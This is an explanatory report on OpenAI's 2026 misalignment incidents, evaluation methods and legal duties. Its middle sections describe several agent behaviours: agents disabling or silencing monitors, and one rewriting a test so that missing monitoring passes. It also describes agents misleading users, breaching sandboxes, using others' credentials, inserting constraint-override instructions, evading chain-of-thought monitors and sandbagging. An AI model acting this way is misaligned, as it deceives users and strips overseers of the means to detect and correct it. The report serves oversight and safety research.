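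OpenAI decided in September that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), such a model could cause severe cyber harm if an attacker misused it or if it took unauthorised actions by itself. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards had to cover both risks before deployment and during development. It therefore had to address misalignment to justify releasing Astra, even though it still classed the model by its cyber capability.

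OpenAI cited a new test based on the July breach as evidence of better alignment, and called Astra its most aligned model so far. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, tried to attack forbidden targets in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found the released version, GPT-6 Astra, more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a different set of simulations. Both results may be accurate, since the tests covered different situations.

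### A second escape in September

On 20 September, an internal research model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The new monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI said the run had not stopped automatically as expected, which left staff confused about whether to stop it.

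Detection had improved greatly since July, but OpenAI still had trouble deciding how to respond to an alert. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Once someone cancels that permission, the model stops producing output for the job within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests. A person or a monitoring system still has to decide when to stop a job.

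### The standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Astra was not the model that had escaped eight days earlier. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Tests had also found more deceptive behaviour in Astra than in its predecessor.

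Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, drawing on The Wall Street Journal's original report, adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission and used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. It had also become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of stopping early. Jain said it was hard to balance these qualities because users want an agent that works through obstacles but also respects limits. The agents in the July breach had also been persistent.

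In this case OpenAI made release depend on the model's tendencies, but its published framework has no threshold for either of the tendencies Jain named. Outsiders know what the tests covered, but OpenAI has not published GPT-6.1's scores or the standard it missed, so they can't tell how badly the model failed or whether OpenAI set the standard before it saw the results.

The next release makes the standard harder to infer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The model's system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 had fallen short. GPT-6.2's problem may have been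 milder, or of a kind that OpenAI considered less serious, but the public evidence does not show what threshold the company used.

GPT-6.2 showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz plausibly argues that similar scores on increasingly misleading tests mean OpenAI is losing ground.

OpenAI planned to keep using GPT-6.1's base model, investigate what had gone wrong, and reward the correct behaviour through further reinforcement learning, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. As with xAI's training for honesty, OpenAI would need new tests, or evidence from the model's actual work, to check whether its behaviour had improved or only its test scores.

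### Three stages with a safety review between them

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out the process that had developed since July. A model passes through three stages and needs a safety review before it can move from one to the next.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What it may have access to | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Staff who train and test it | Restricted environments, with no live internet access during frontier training | Sandboxing and monitoring |
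| Internal deployment | Employees doing practical work | The wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal systems | Alignment, system-level controls and monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organisations outside OpenAI | Whatever users connect, such as their own computers | Alignment, system-level controls and monitoring |

During research, OpenAI restricts what a model can reach because it does not fully rely on the model's alignment to prevent harm. Employees then need to give the model more access for useful work, so OpenAI has to depend more on its behaviour. Evidence of alignment therefore matters before the model leaves research, which may be months before any customer uses it.

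Each review assesses whether the protections together are enough for the model's abilities and access. A highly capable model might be acceptable in a closed environment but not on an employee's computer.

In September, OpenAI still called safety cases an aspiration. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company's guidelines for reinforcement learning that month also recommended setting thresholds that would block a training run if a model recognised too many tests. By November, every OpenAI research job that runs a model as an agent had to have an approved safety case, according to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*.

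The requirement is compatible with September's caution if OpenAI accepts written arguments that are less rigorous than it hopes to achieve. It still puts the burden of justification on researchers, who now need an approved argument to run a test at all. Before July, staff allowed a suspicious test to continue because they saw no need to stop it. How much protection the requirement gives depends on how often reviewers reject weak arguments, and OpenAI has not released figures on this.

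The Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee are still involved, but in November OpenAI said only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which is looser than the 2025 framework. Neither document lets an outside body block a release.

### A rewrite still to come

OpenAI said in August that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. It does not appear to have published the new version. In late September it was still working on a framework to codify its training practices. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November OpenAI rated a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical under its existing scheme. OpenAI also assessed GPT-6.2 in the same three Tracked Categories it chose in 2025.

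OpenAI has stopped training because of misaligned behaviour and withheld a model after alignment tests, even though the Research Categories still have no thresholds of their own in the published text. Its August announcement did not say what would happen to these categories.

The difference matters because California's law requires OpenAI to follow its published framework. OpenAI can change an internal practice more easily than a written commitment, and outsiders may not notice the change. If a rival released a much stronger model next month, the published framework would not clearly prevent OpenAI from lowering the standard that GPT-6.1 failed to meet. However, OpenAI has revised its methods several times since July, and a framework written in August would not have included what the company learned in September.

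It is also unclear whether OpenAI still has a preparedness team. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all report to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

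The two accounts disagree mainly about whether a team still exists, and less about who does the work. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, OpenAI had already spread preparedness work across several teams by April 2025 and placed its governance under the Safety Advisory Group. In OpenAI's denial, the spokesperson named leaders for the three Tracked Categories but nobody for the Research Categories, though staff elsewhere in the company may handle them.

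### What prompted the change

OpenAI said it made its August changes mainly because of the breach and Astra's cyber capability, and that rapid progress in its research had made the work more urgent. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI also said the changes were not solely a response to the breach.

The order of events suggests that the breach played a large role. OpenAI paused risky research runs immediately after discovering it, before the finding about Astra. But cyber capability determined how strict many of the rules became, and Astra and other cyber models received the tightest controls. Cyber capability also made reward hacking much more dangerous. OpenAI had known about reward hacking for a decade, since an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle around collecting points instead of finishing the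 race. It became a threat to other companies once models could break into their servers.

Public pressure was also growing. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed break-ins by their own models and that members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill. By the time OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, it had admitted to further incidents involving government websites, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined calls for slower AI development. Releasing a model with known deception problems would have been embarrassing.

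An earlier decision suggests that OpenAI did not need outside pressure to act. It had withdrawn an internal model that ignored instructions to keep its test results private and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that no law required the withdrawal and that OpenAI did not disclose the incident for at least ten weeks. The company therefore acted before the public knew about the problem.

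OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 is the clearest example of one based on misalignment, because the company's stated objections concerned the model's behaviour rather than its abilities. Bad behaviour and strong cyber skills together explain the August pauses better than either does alone. Pressure may have affected how quickly OpenAI acted and how much it disclosed, but its influence can't be distinguished from that of the other factors using the public record.

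In May and June, OpenAI's staff saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet, but this evidence of misalignment was not enough by itself to stop the tests. Better measurement would have helped, but on 27 June the on-call team already had an alert and knew which test had caused it, and no rule required them to stop.

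## How OpenAI turns an observed failure into a standing test

OpenAI's staff saw agents communicating without permission weeks before the Hugging Face breach, but they could not tell from one sighting whether the next model would behave better or worse. A developer needs a repeatable test to find that out. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) explains how the company builds such tests from failures it has already seen and how it looks for failures the tests would miss.

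### From a failure to a fixed set of tasks

Some failures appear in training. OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misaligned behaviour during reinforcement learning, so staff can see when it is becoming more common and decide whether to continue, change or pause the run.

Other failures turn up when people use a model for real work. OpenAI monitors its employees' agents. It also has AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for points where the user's mood got worse, but only if the user's settings allow this. OpenAI found that such conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain breaches of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The company uses the user's mood only to decide where to look, and does not train models to improve it.

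OpenAI also searches for failures with auditor agents, AI systems that get a large computing budget to find ways a model might misbehave. An auditor changes a task or its surroundings, watches what the model does, and adapts its next attempt. Through these audits, OpenAI has caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, trying to cross a sandbox boundary to recover lost data, and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

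When an audit exposes a gap in the existing tests, OpenAI first validates the finding, because an auditor that can change everything about a situation may produce one that no user would create. Staff then build what OpenAI calls a static eval, a fixed set of tasks with defined criteria for judging the model's response. Later models get the same tasks, so OpenAI can see whether a known problem is shrinking or coming back.

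One complete example dates from July. OpenAI had given a few employees access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. The same model had disproved a famous geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. It failed in ways that the pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

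OpenAI did much the same after the Hugging Face breach, building a test of whether models attack forbidden targets. GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives GPT-5.6 Sol's rate as 56 percent, while The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra* gives it as 48 percent. OpenAI had warned in its preview card for GPT-5.6 that it takes comparison figures from recent snapshots of older models, so they may vary slightly between cards. The eight-point difference is more than slight, but it hardly affects the comparison with Astra, whose rate was zero.

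A comparison can also reveal a regression without stopping a release. In coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, including by taking actions nobody had asked for. OpenAI noted that the absolute rates were low and released the model.

### The agent that silenced its monitor

One well-documented failure began on 3 October, when a researcher asked an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol to turn employee feedback from Slack, a workplace chat service, into evaluation tasks, and told it not to send any messages. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that the agent had processed 82 messages when the job stalled because the system that monitors for misalignment could not save its reasons to a database. The researcher told the agent to change where the reasons were saved and run the job again. The agent gave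 the work to a subagent, a second agent under its direction.

The agent at first concluded that the ban on messages did not cover automatic safety alerts, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). The subagent agreed and warned against silencing them. The agent then reversed itself and ordered the subagent to suppress the alerts. The subagent emptied their recipient lists and made suppression a condition for saving any result. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no human got an alert. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

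OpenAI detected the change the same day. It did not rate the case P0, its highest severity level and the only one that immediately pages the security team, and its systems did not automatically stop the run.

Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent dropped the monitor while copying some code, even though another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. Its subagent also replaced a test that checked for monitoring with one that required monitoring to be absent. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, the agent said it had not. Such misbehaviour can damage the tests themselves. A developer relying on the rewritten test would have taken a missing monitor as a pass.

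OpenAI concluded that both agents had "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken" the safeguards, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports. It could not explain why. The agents may not have understood what the monitoring was for, or they may have a tendency to evade this kind of monitoring in particular. OpenAI planned three kinds of experiment to find out:

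- Paired evaluations compare how a model behaves in two closely matched situations. In one, for example, the obstacle might be a misalignment monitor, and in the other an ordinary alert about disk space. An agent that silences both equally often is probably reading its instructions too broadly. One that silences mainly the misalignment monitor has a more worrying tendency.
- Resampling restarts the recorded run from the same point many times. If the agent suppressed the alerts in 30 of 100 continuations, OpenAI would know that the original decision was no fluke. It would still not know how often agents reach such a point in ordinary work.
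- Probing examines the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it works, for signs of why it made its choice.

The public record covers only the first part of the procedure. OpenAI's December post cites the alerts case as something monitoring found, but none of the kinds of failure it lists for the GPT-6.2 tests is specifically about disabling a monitor. The closest is a test of whether agents get around explicit denials.

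OpenAI fixed the immediate problem before it had a test for it. Auto-Review, an automatic check that the company requires for all internal use of its coding agent Codex, now detects and blocks attempts to disable misalignment monitoring. OpenAI had also seen agents launch new deployments with monitoring turned off, and it plans to terminate any workload that does not meet its monitoring requirements. Leaving the gap open to collect better data would have been reckless, but the fixes make later observations harder to interpret, because OpenAI cannot see what a blocked agent would have done next.

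### Who decides what OpenAI publishes

Outsiders know about these cases because of a reporting framework that OpenAI introduced in September. Until then, the company had published such findings irregularly. Early that month, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received some 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, the company said that it did not consider the activity a security incident and that the activity resembled behaviour it had already reported.

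OpenAI published the new process on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with reports on six cases. Any OpenAI employee can flag a case. OpenAI's senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether it needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI's technical staff decide whether to make it public, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

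Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three disclosure tracks. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases have no deadline. The two monitoring cases became public on 20 October, 12 business days after the first and 10 after the second, which would fit the 12-day track. OpenAI published them without explaining the agents' behaviour. This is one advantage of the framework, because the company had often waited to collect several cases in one report. The oldest of the first six cases dated from October 2025.

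OpenAI publishes only some cases. It prioritises new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety, according to IT-Online. A familiar failure could therefore stay unpublished however often it happened. One of OpenAI's two reasons for saying nothing about the wiki was a resemblance to earlier behaviour, and such a resemblance could still count against disclosure. OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

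OpenAI also warned against using the reports to estimate how common misalignment is. In one report, an unreleased research model wrote summaries of its work so that it could continue after running out of space. OpenAI found 27 summaries in which the model had inserted instructions to disregard its normal constraints. This shows that the behaviour was not a single accident, but calculating a rate would also require knowing how many summaries OpenAI checked.

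### The GPT-6.2 tests

The fixed tests do produce rates. For its GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI describes tests of five kinds of failure:

- Circumventing restrictions, where an agent bypasses an explicit denial or attacks systems outside its task.
- Misleading users, where a model hides or misrepresents an obstacle that kept it from finishing.
- Taking improper actions, where an agent does something destructive, exposes sensitive data or exceeds its permissions in a realistic workplace.
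- Unauthorised coordination, where an agent carries out another agent's unauthorised request.
- Violating behavioural requirements, where a model fails to follow the principles of the Model Spec.

The only known regression was leaving known obstacles out of reports, which falls under misleading users. It affected both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The two models roughly matched GPT-6 Astra on most of the other tests. OpenAI's overview, as quoted by Mowshowitz, summarised these results without figures, so the size of the regression is unclear.

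OpenAI has not named a pass mark for any of the five. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems calls the bar that GPT-6.1 Astra missed "extremely high" but gives no number.

The omitted obstacles matter more because GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released externally after rating it High for AI self-improvement. In OpenAI's threat model for self-improvement, a model might corrupt the research that later safety decisions rely on, for instance by altering evaluation results or giving researchers misleading accounts of experiments. An agent that leaves a known obstacle out of its report has given a mild form of misleading account. OpenAI therefore has both a measurement of the tendency and an explanation of how it could lead to severe harm, two of the things it lacked for shutdown resistance in 2025. It has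 not published how often a model would have to give misleading reports for this to become a serious danger.

### When a model recognises a test

A fixed test becomes less useful if models learn to recognize it. More capable models are better at noticing odd tool responses, made-up data, or obstacles that seem deliberately placed. A setting that one generation of models took for real may look artificial to the next, so OpenAI has to keep making its tests more realistic. Each improvement also makes new scores harder to compare with old ones.

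In 2025, OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about a set of rules against scheming before they acted. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions, meaning deliberate withholding or distortion of relevant information, fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. OpenAI cautioned that a growing ability to recognise tests might account for part of the improvement, which reflects the usual worry that a model behaves well because it knows researchers are watching.

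By December 2026 OpenAI had evidence that tests can also overstate how often models ignore warnings. Models that often engage in metagaming (reasoning about the test itself and what the testers want) respected warnings more often in production, where people use them for real work, than in comparable test cases. OpenAI's experiments suggest that a model's beliefs about the test's purpose partly explain the gap. For example, a model in an obviously artificial setting might treat "do not access this server" as part of a puzzle it is supposed to get around, but obey the same words from an ordinary user.

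The models that did better on the test also tended to do better in production, so the scores were useful for ranking them. Suppose two models ignore warnings in 10 and 5 percent of test cases but in 4 and 2 percent of real ones. The test ranks the models correctly but overstates both rates by a factor of 2.5. A developer can use such a test to compare models, but a pass mark requires an accurate rate. This is a good reason for OpenAI to track changes between generations, although performance could then worsen through a series of small declines, none of which looks alarming on its own.

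Google DeepMind found a similar pattern in Gemini. The company's interpretability team ran Gemini in three public sets of test scenarios and had another AI model read its full reasoning to judge whether Gemini thought the situation was real. In one scenario, Gemini had 15 attempts to guess a number between 1 and 1,024. With reliable hints of "higher" or "lower", it could always have found the number within 11 guesses by halving the range each time. But the hints were wrong 30 percent of the time, so no honest strategy was certain to work. Researchers told Gemini not to cheat and, in one version, that it could give up. It still frequently looked up the answer in a file or found another way around the puzzle.

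Overall, Gemini behaved unethically almost as often when it had clearly recognised that a scenario was artificial as when it had not. But it took fewer unethical actions when it interpreted the scenario as a trap or a safety test, and more when it interpreted it as a puzzle, a test of ability or a simulation without consequences. In a few cases it identified the scenario as a possible ethics test and misbehaved anyway, and in one of these it described the puzzle as clever.

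These findings are correlations. The researchers thought it plausible that Gemini's interpretation caused its behaviour, but they did not show this. They analysed only Gemini's reasoning, because they had no access to the full reasoning of the Claude and GPT comparison models, and those models mostly handled the scenarios as intended. The practical difficulty remains, because if tests can make a model look either better or worse than it is, a developer cannot treat its score as even the lowest plausible rate of misbehaviour.

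Dismissing bad results as role-play would also be a mistake. The researchers acknowledged that a model that readily treats a test as a puzzle to solve may do the same in real use when a problem resembles a puzzle. The obvious remedy is to make the tests more realistic, but they found it very hard to draw out surprising behaviour without some drama in the scenario.

### Replaying real work

In a deployment simulation, OpenAI takes a fixed set of real conversations, removes identifying details, and has different models continue each one from the same point. In ordinary monitoring, a new model may seem to improve only because its users have moved on to easier tasks. Testing every model on the same conversations solves this problem.

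Agents are harder to replay because they act on files and programs that may have changed since the original session. OpenAI gives a separate language model a snapshot of the code repository and a record of the original tool calls, which it uses to simulate plausible responses to the new agent's actions. If the first agent opened one file and the new agent opens another, the model can still supply the second file's contents. OpenAI can then run the same agent many times from the same context.

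Real conversations contain fewer artificial cues than written scenarios, but the simulated responses can reintroduce them. A simulator might list a file in one reply and report it missing in the next, and an alert agent would know that something was wrong. OpenAI's December post gives no figure for how often its models recognise these replays. The company commits to improving the simulations and checking that their results still predict behaviour in live use. That check has to happen during internal use or after release, so the method cannot completely replace observation in either setting.

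### The arithmetic of rare failures

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss rare failures. As with Google DeepMind's shutdown runs, 1,000 independent trials without a failure rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above roughly 0.3 percent. A rate of 0.3 percent would produce about 30,000 failures over ten million runs.

The 30,000 is an upper bound. The true number could be zero, and most of the failures might be trivial, but the developer can't tell from the clean result whether either is true. The upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so a developer would need about 30 million clean trials to be equally confident of no more than one failure in ten million runs.

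The calculation also overstates how much most real tests show, because their trials are not independent. Google DeepMind ran one of its benchmarks 400 times, but those runs came from 40 environments, each in two versions. If a model had passed all 400, the formula would give a bound of about 0.75 percent. If its behaviour depended mainly on the environment, the runs would be closer to 40 independent trials, and the bound would be about 7 percent. Repeating the same scenarios thousands of times would do little to lower it.

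A developer can get around some of this by searching for failures, as OpenAI does with its auditors. An auditor may find in a day a combination of circumstances that random sampling would take years to hit. But because auditors choose cases that are likely to go wrong, their results can't be used to estimate how often failures occur. Finding a failure proves that it is possible, but finding none doesn't put an upper bound on the failure rate. Monitoring live use covers far more runs than any test, but it can catch only what the monitors recognise.

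OpenAI treats a score on a fixed test as one piece of evidence and combines it with controlled experiments, adversarial testing, and observations from training and internal use. An auditor can find failures that the fixed tests do not cover, and live use can show whether a test's ranking of models still holds. OpenAI intends to make auditing a core part of the evidence in its safety cases.

Combining these methods is less reassuring if several of them share a weakness. A model that recognises tests may also recognise replays and audits. OpenAI found that models of GPT-6 Astra's class could evade monitoring of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions, mainly when testers had told them to. According to Transformer, OpenAI also wrote in Astra's system card that it would probably fail to catch the model if it sandbagged covertly, and one of the company's monitoring researchers, Marcus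 Williams, was "very worried" that Astra was already doing so on safety work. That is one employee's suspicion, but a good score on a static test could not refute it. OpenAI has not published how it weighs these kinds of evidence, so if a model's scores improve while an auditor finds a new problem, outsiders cannot predict whether OpenAI will release the model.

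## Legal duties to assess loss of control

Rules in two large markets require OpenAI to include loss of control in its risk assessments, but they don't set a pass mark, and the company can decide how much weight to give its alignment tests. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to assess this risk before they put a model on the market. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, including those from models that evade control.

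### What the EU Code asks for

The EU's Code of Practice describes how a company can meet its duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Its safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", which for now means those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed.

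The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and names misalignment, deception and self-replication among the possible causes. OpenAI had put self-replication and resistance to shutdown on its research list three months earlier. A signatory can keep such a list but must still assess the risk of loss of control.

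The assessment has six steps:

1. The company writes scenarios in which people lose control of the model.
2. It evaluates the model with state-of-the-art methods, including open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. It must try to minimise the chance that the model sandbags or otherwise deceives the testers.
3. It models the risk by tracing the paths from the model to the harm, much as in a threat model.
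4. It estimates how probable and how severe the harm is.
5. It compares the result with acceptance criteria that it has already written down, and adds a safety margin for weak tests and safeguards that might fail.
6. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds protections and repeats the assessment before it goes ahead with developing, releasing or using the model.

The Code requires the acceptance criteria for loss of control to include measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. For a risk outside the Code's list of four, a company may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable, but not for loss of control. Under its 2025 criteria, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it can measure it, whereas a signatory must find a way to measure loss of control because the Code lists it.

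### What the Code allows when methods are immature

Signatories still have a lot of freedom. They can estimate probability and severity in words, such as "moderate", or "unlikely" combined with "high" impact. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the process as a loop that continues until the risk is acceptable, but signatories decide how much risk is acceptable and judge when they have reached that level.

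The Code also lets a company rely mainly on capability tests. Tiers don't have to include propensities, and the evaluations must cover capabilities, propensities, affordances (such as access to tools) "and/or" effects. A developer could therefore argue that it has complied without measuring how often its model misbehaves.

A company that searches for a qualified outside evaluator and can't find one may proceed without one, but it must treat the lack of an outside evaluator as extra uncertainty. Samwald and colleagues treat poor data in general the same way. They apply the precautionary principle to risks that science cannot yet fully assess, so immature methods justify more caution, not an exemption.

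METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, shows how hard it is to write a measurable tier. It sets two tiers for loss of control. A model reaches the AI research tier if it can complete, with 50 percent reliability, machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles researchers' speed. It reaches the sabotage tier if it "could" do things such as subvert monitoring or secretly make a successor misaligned. METR sets no score for the sabotage tier, and warns that its tier descriptions don't always explain how to measure them.

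### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of the following:

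- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Only the weapons case assumes a human attacker, so a misaligned model could create a catastrophic risk under the act regardless of how its developer categorizes it.

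A large developer must have a framework that describes how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies protections, and uses outside assessors. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews all this before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal-use assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

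The act leaves the content of the framework to the developer. It does not set thresholds or forbid the release of a model that crosses one, and a developer can truthfully write that its methods for assessing loss of control are exploratory. A developer can also weaken its framework without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. But breaking a commitment while it is in the framework can lead to a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can sue for.

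### When a company must report an incident

Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also lists major property damage, but the enacted law does not. A model's deception can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the model uses it to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

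The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so it would probably qualify only as deception. Even that is debatable, because OpenAI found that none of the agents' attempts to falsify records altered the logs its monitors use. The agent that silenced its monitor's alerts in October fits the definition better because it was doing ordinary work, but OpenAI could argue that the incident did not materially increase catastrophic risk. The act exempts incident reports from public records requests, so outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI reported either case.

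The breach is easier to classify under the EU Code. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, whether or not anyone was hurt. Such breaches explicitly include cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. OpenAI connected the breach to its models on 20 July and announced it the next day. A Commission official quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission before going public, but did not describe the briefings as formal incident reports.

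### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how it meets SB 53 and the EU Code. The document is its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it needs under the EU Code. OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

In the new framework, OpenAI combines the European and Californian definitions of loss of control and sets three tiers:

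| Tier | Ability to do complex work | Ability to deceive or evade monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes multi-step tasks, but below expert level | Deceives in narrow situations when heavily prompted |
| 2 | Roughly matches a human expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades several detection methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

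These tiers cover much of what OpenAI still treats as research in its Preparedness Framework:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Place of loss of control | Split between a Tracked Category (self-improvement) and several Research Categories | One of four systemic risks |
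| Thresholds | For self-improvement only | Three tiers, exploratory except for self-improvement |
| Estimate of probability and severity | Not required for Research Categories | OpenAI says it makes one |
| Effect on release | Research Categories have no release threshold of their own | OpenAI does not deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Response at the top level | Halt development until OpenAI has worked out adequate safeguards | No specific halt |

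So a risk can be a research matter in one document and an assessed risk in the other. For example, undermining safeguards is a Research Category in the Preparedness Framework, but the ability to evade monitoring helps define Tier 2 in the governance framework. The documents differ because OpenAI uses the Preparedness Framework to decide which risks get its own strictest rules, and the governance framework to meet a legal requirement. The governance framework also sets a much lower bar for severe harm, so it covers incidents that the Preparedness Framework would leave out.

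By using the word "exploratory", OpenAI still treats loss of control partly as a research topic in the legal document. OpenAI says it uses its cyber tiers as "measurable thresholds for decision-making" but doesn't say this about its loss-of-control tiers, although the Code requires measurable tiers for both. It also doesn't specify how often a model must escape detection to do so "reliably". OpenAI has found that models of GPT-6 Astra's class can evade monitoring of their reasoning under adversarial conditions, but it is unclear from the published tiers whether that would be enough for Tier 2. The Commission receives a fuller version of the framework, which may be more precise.

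OpenAI's tiers, like Google's misalignment threshold, describe only what a model is able to do. So a model that often resisted shutdown but was easy to catch could stay in Tier 1, even though OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes being unable to shut a model down.

The new framework applies to models that OpenAI has released, but only "in some cases" to internal ones. OpenAI does not specify which internal models, although one internal research model caused most of the damage in the Hugging Face breach.

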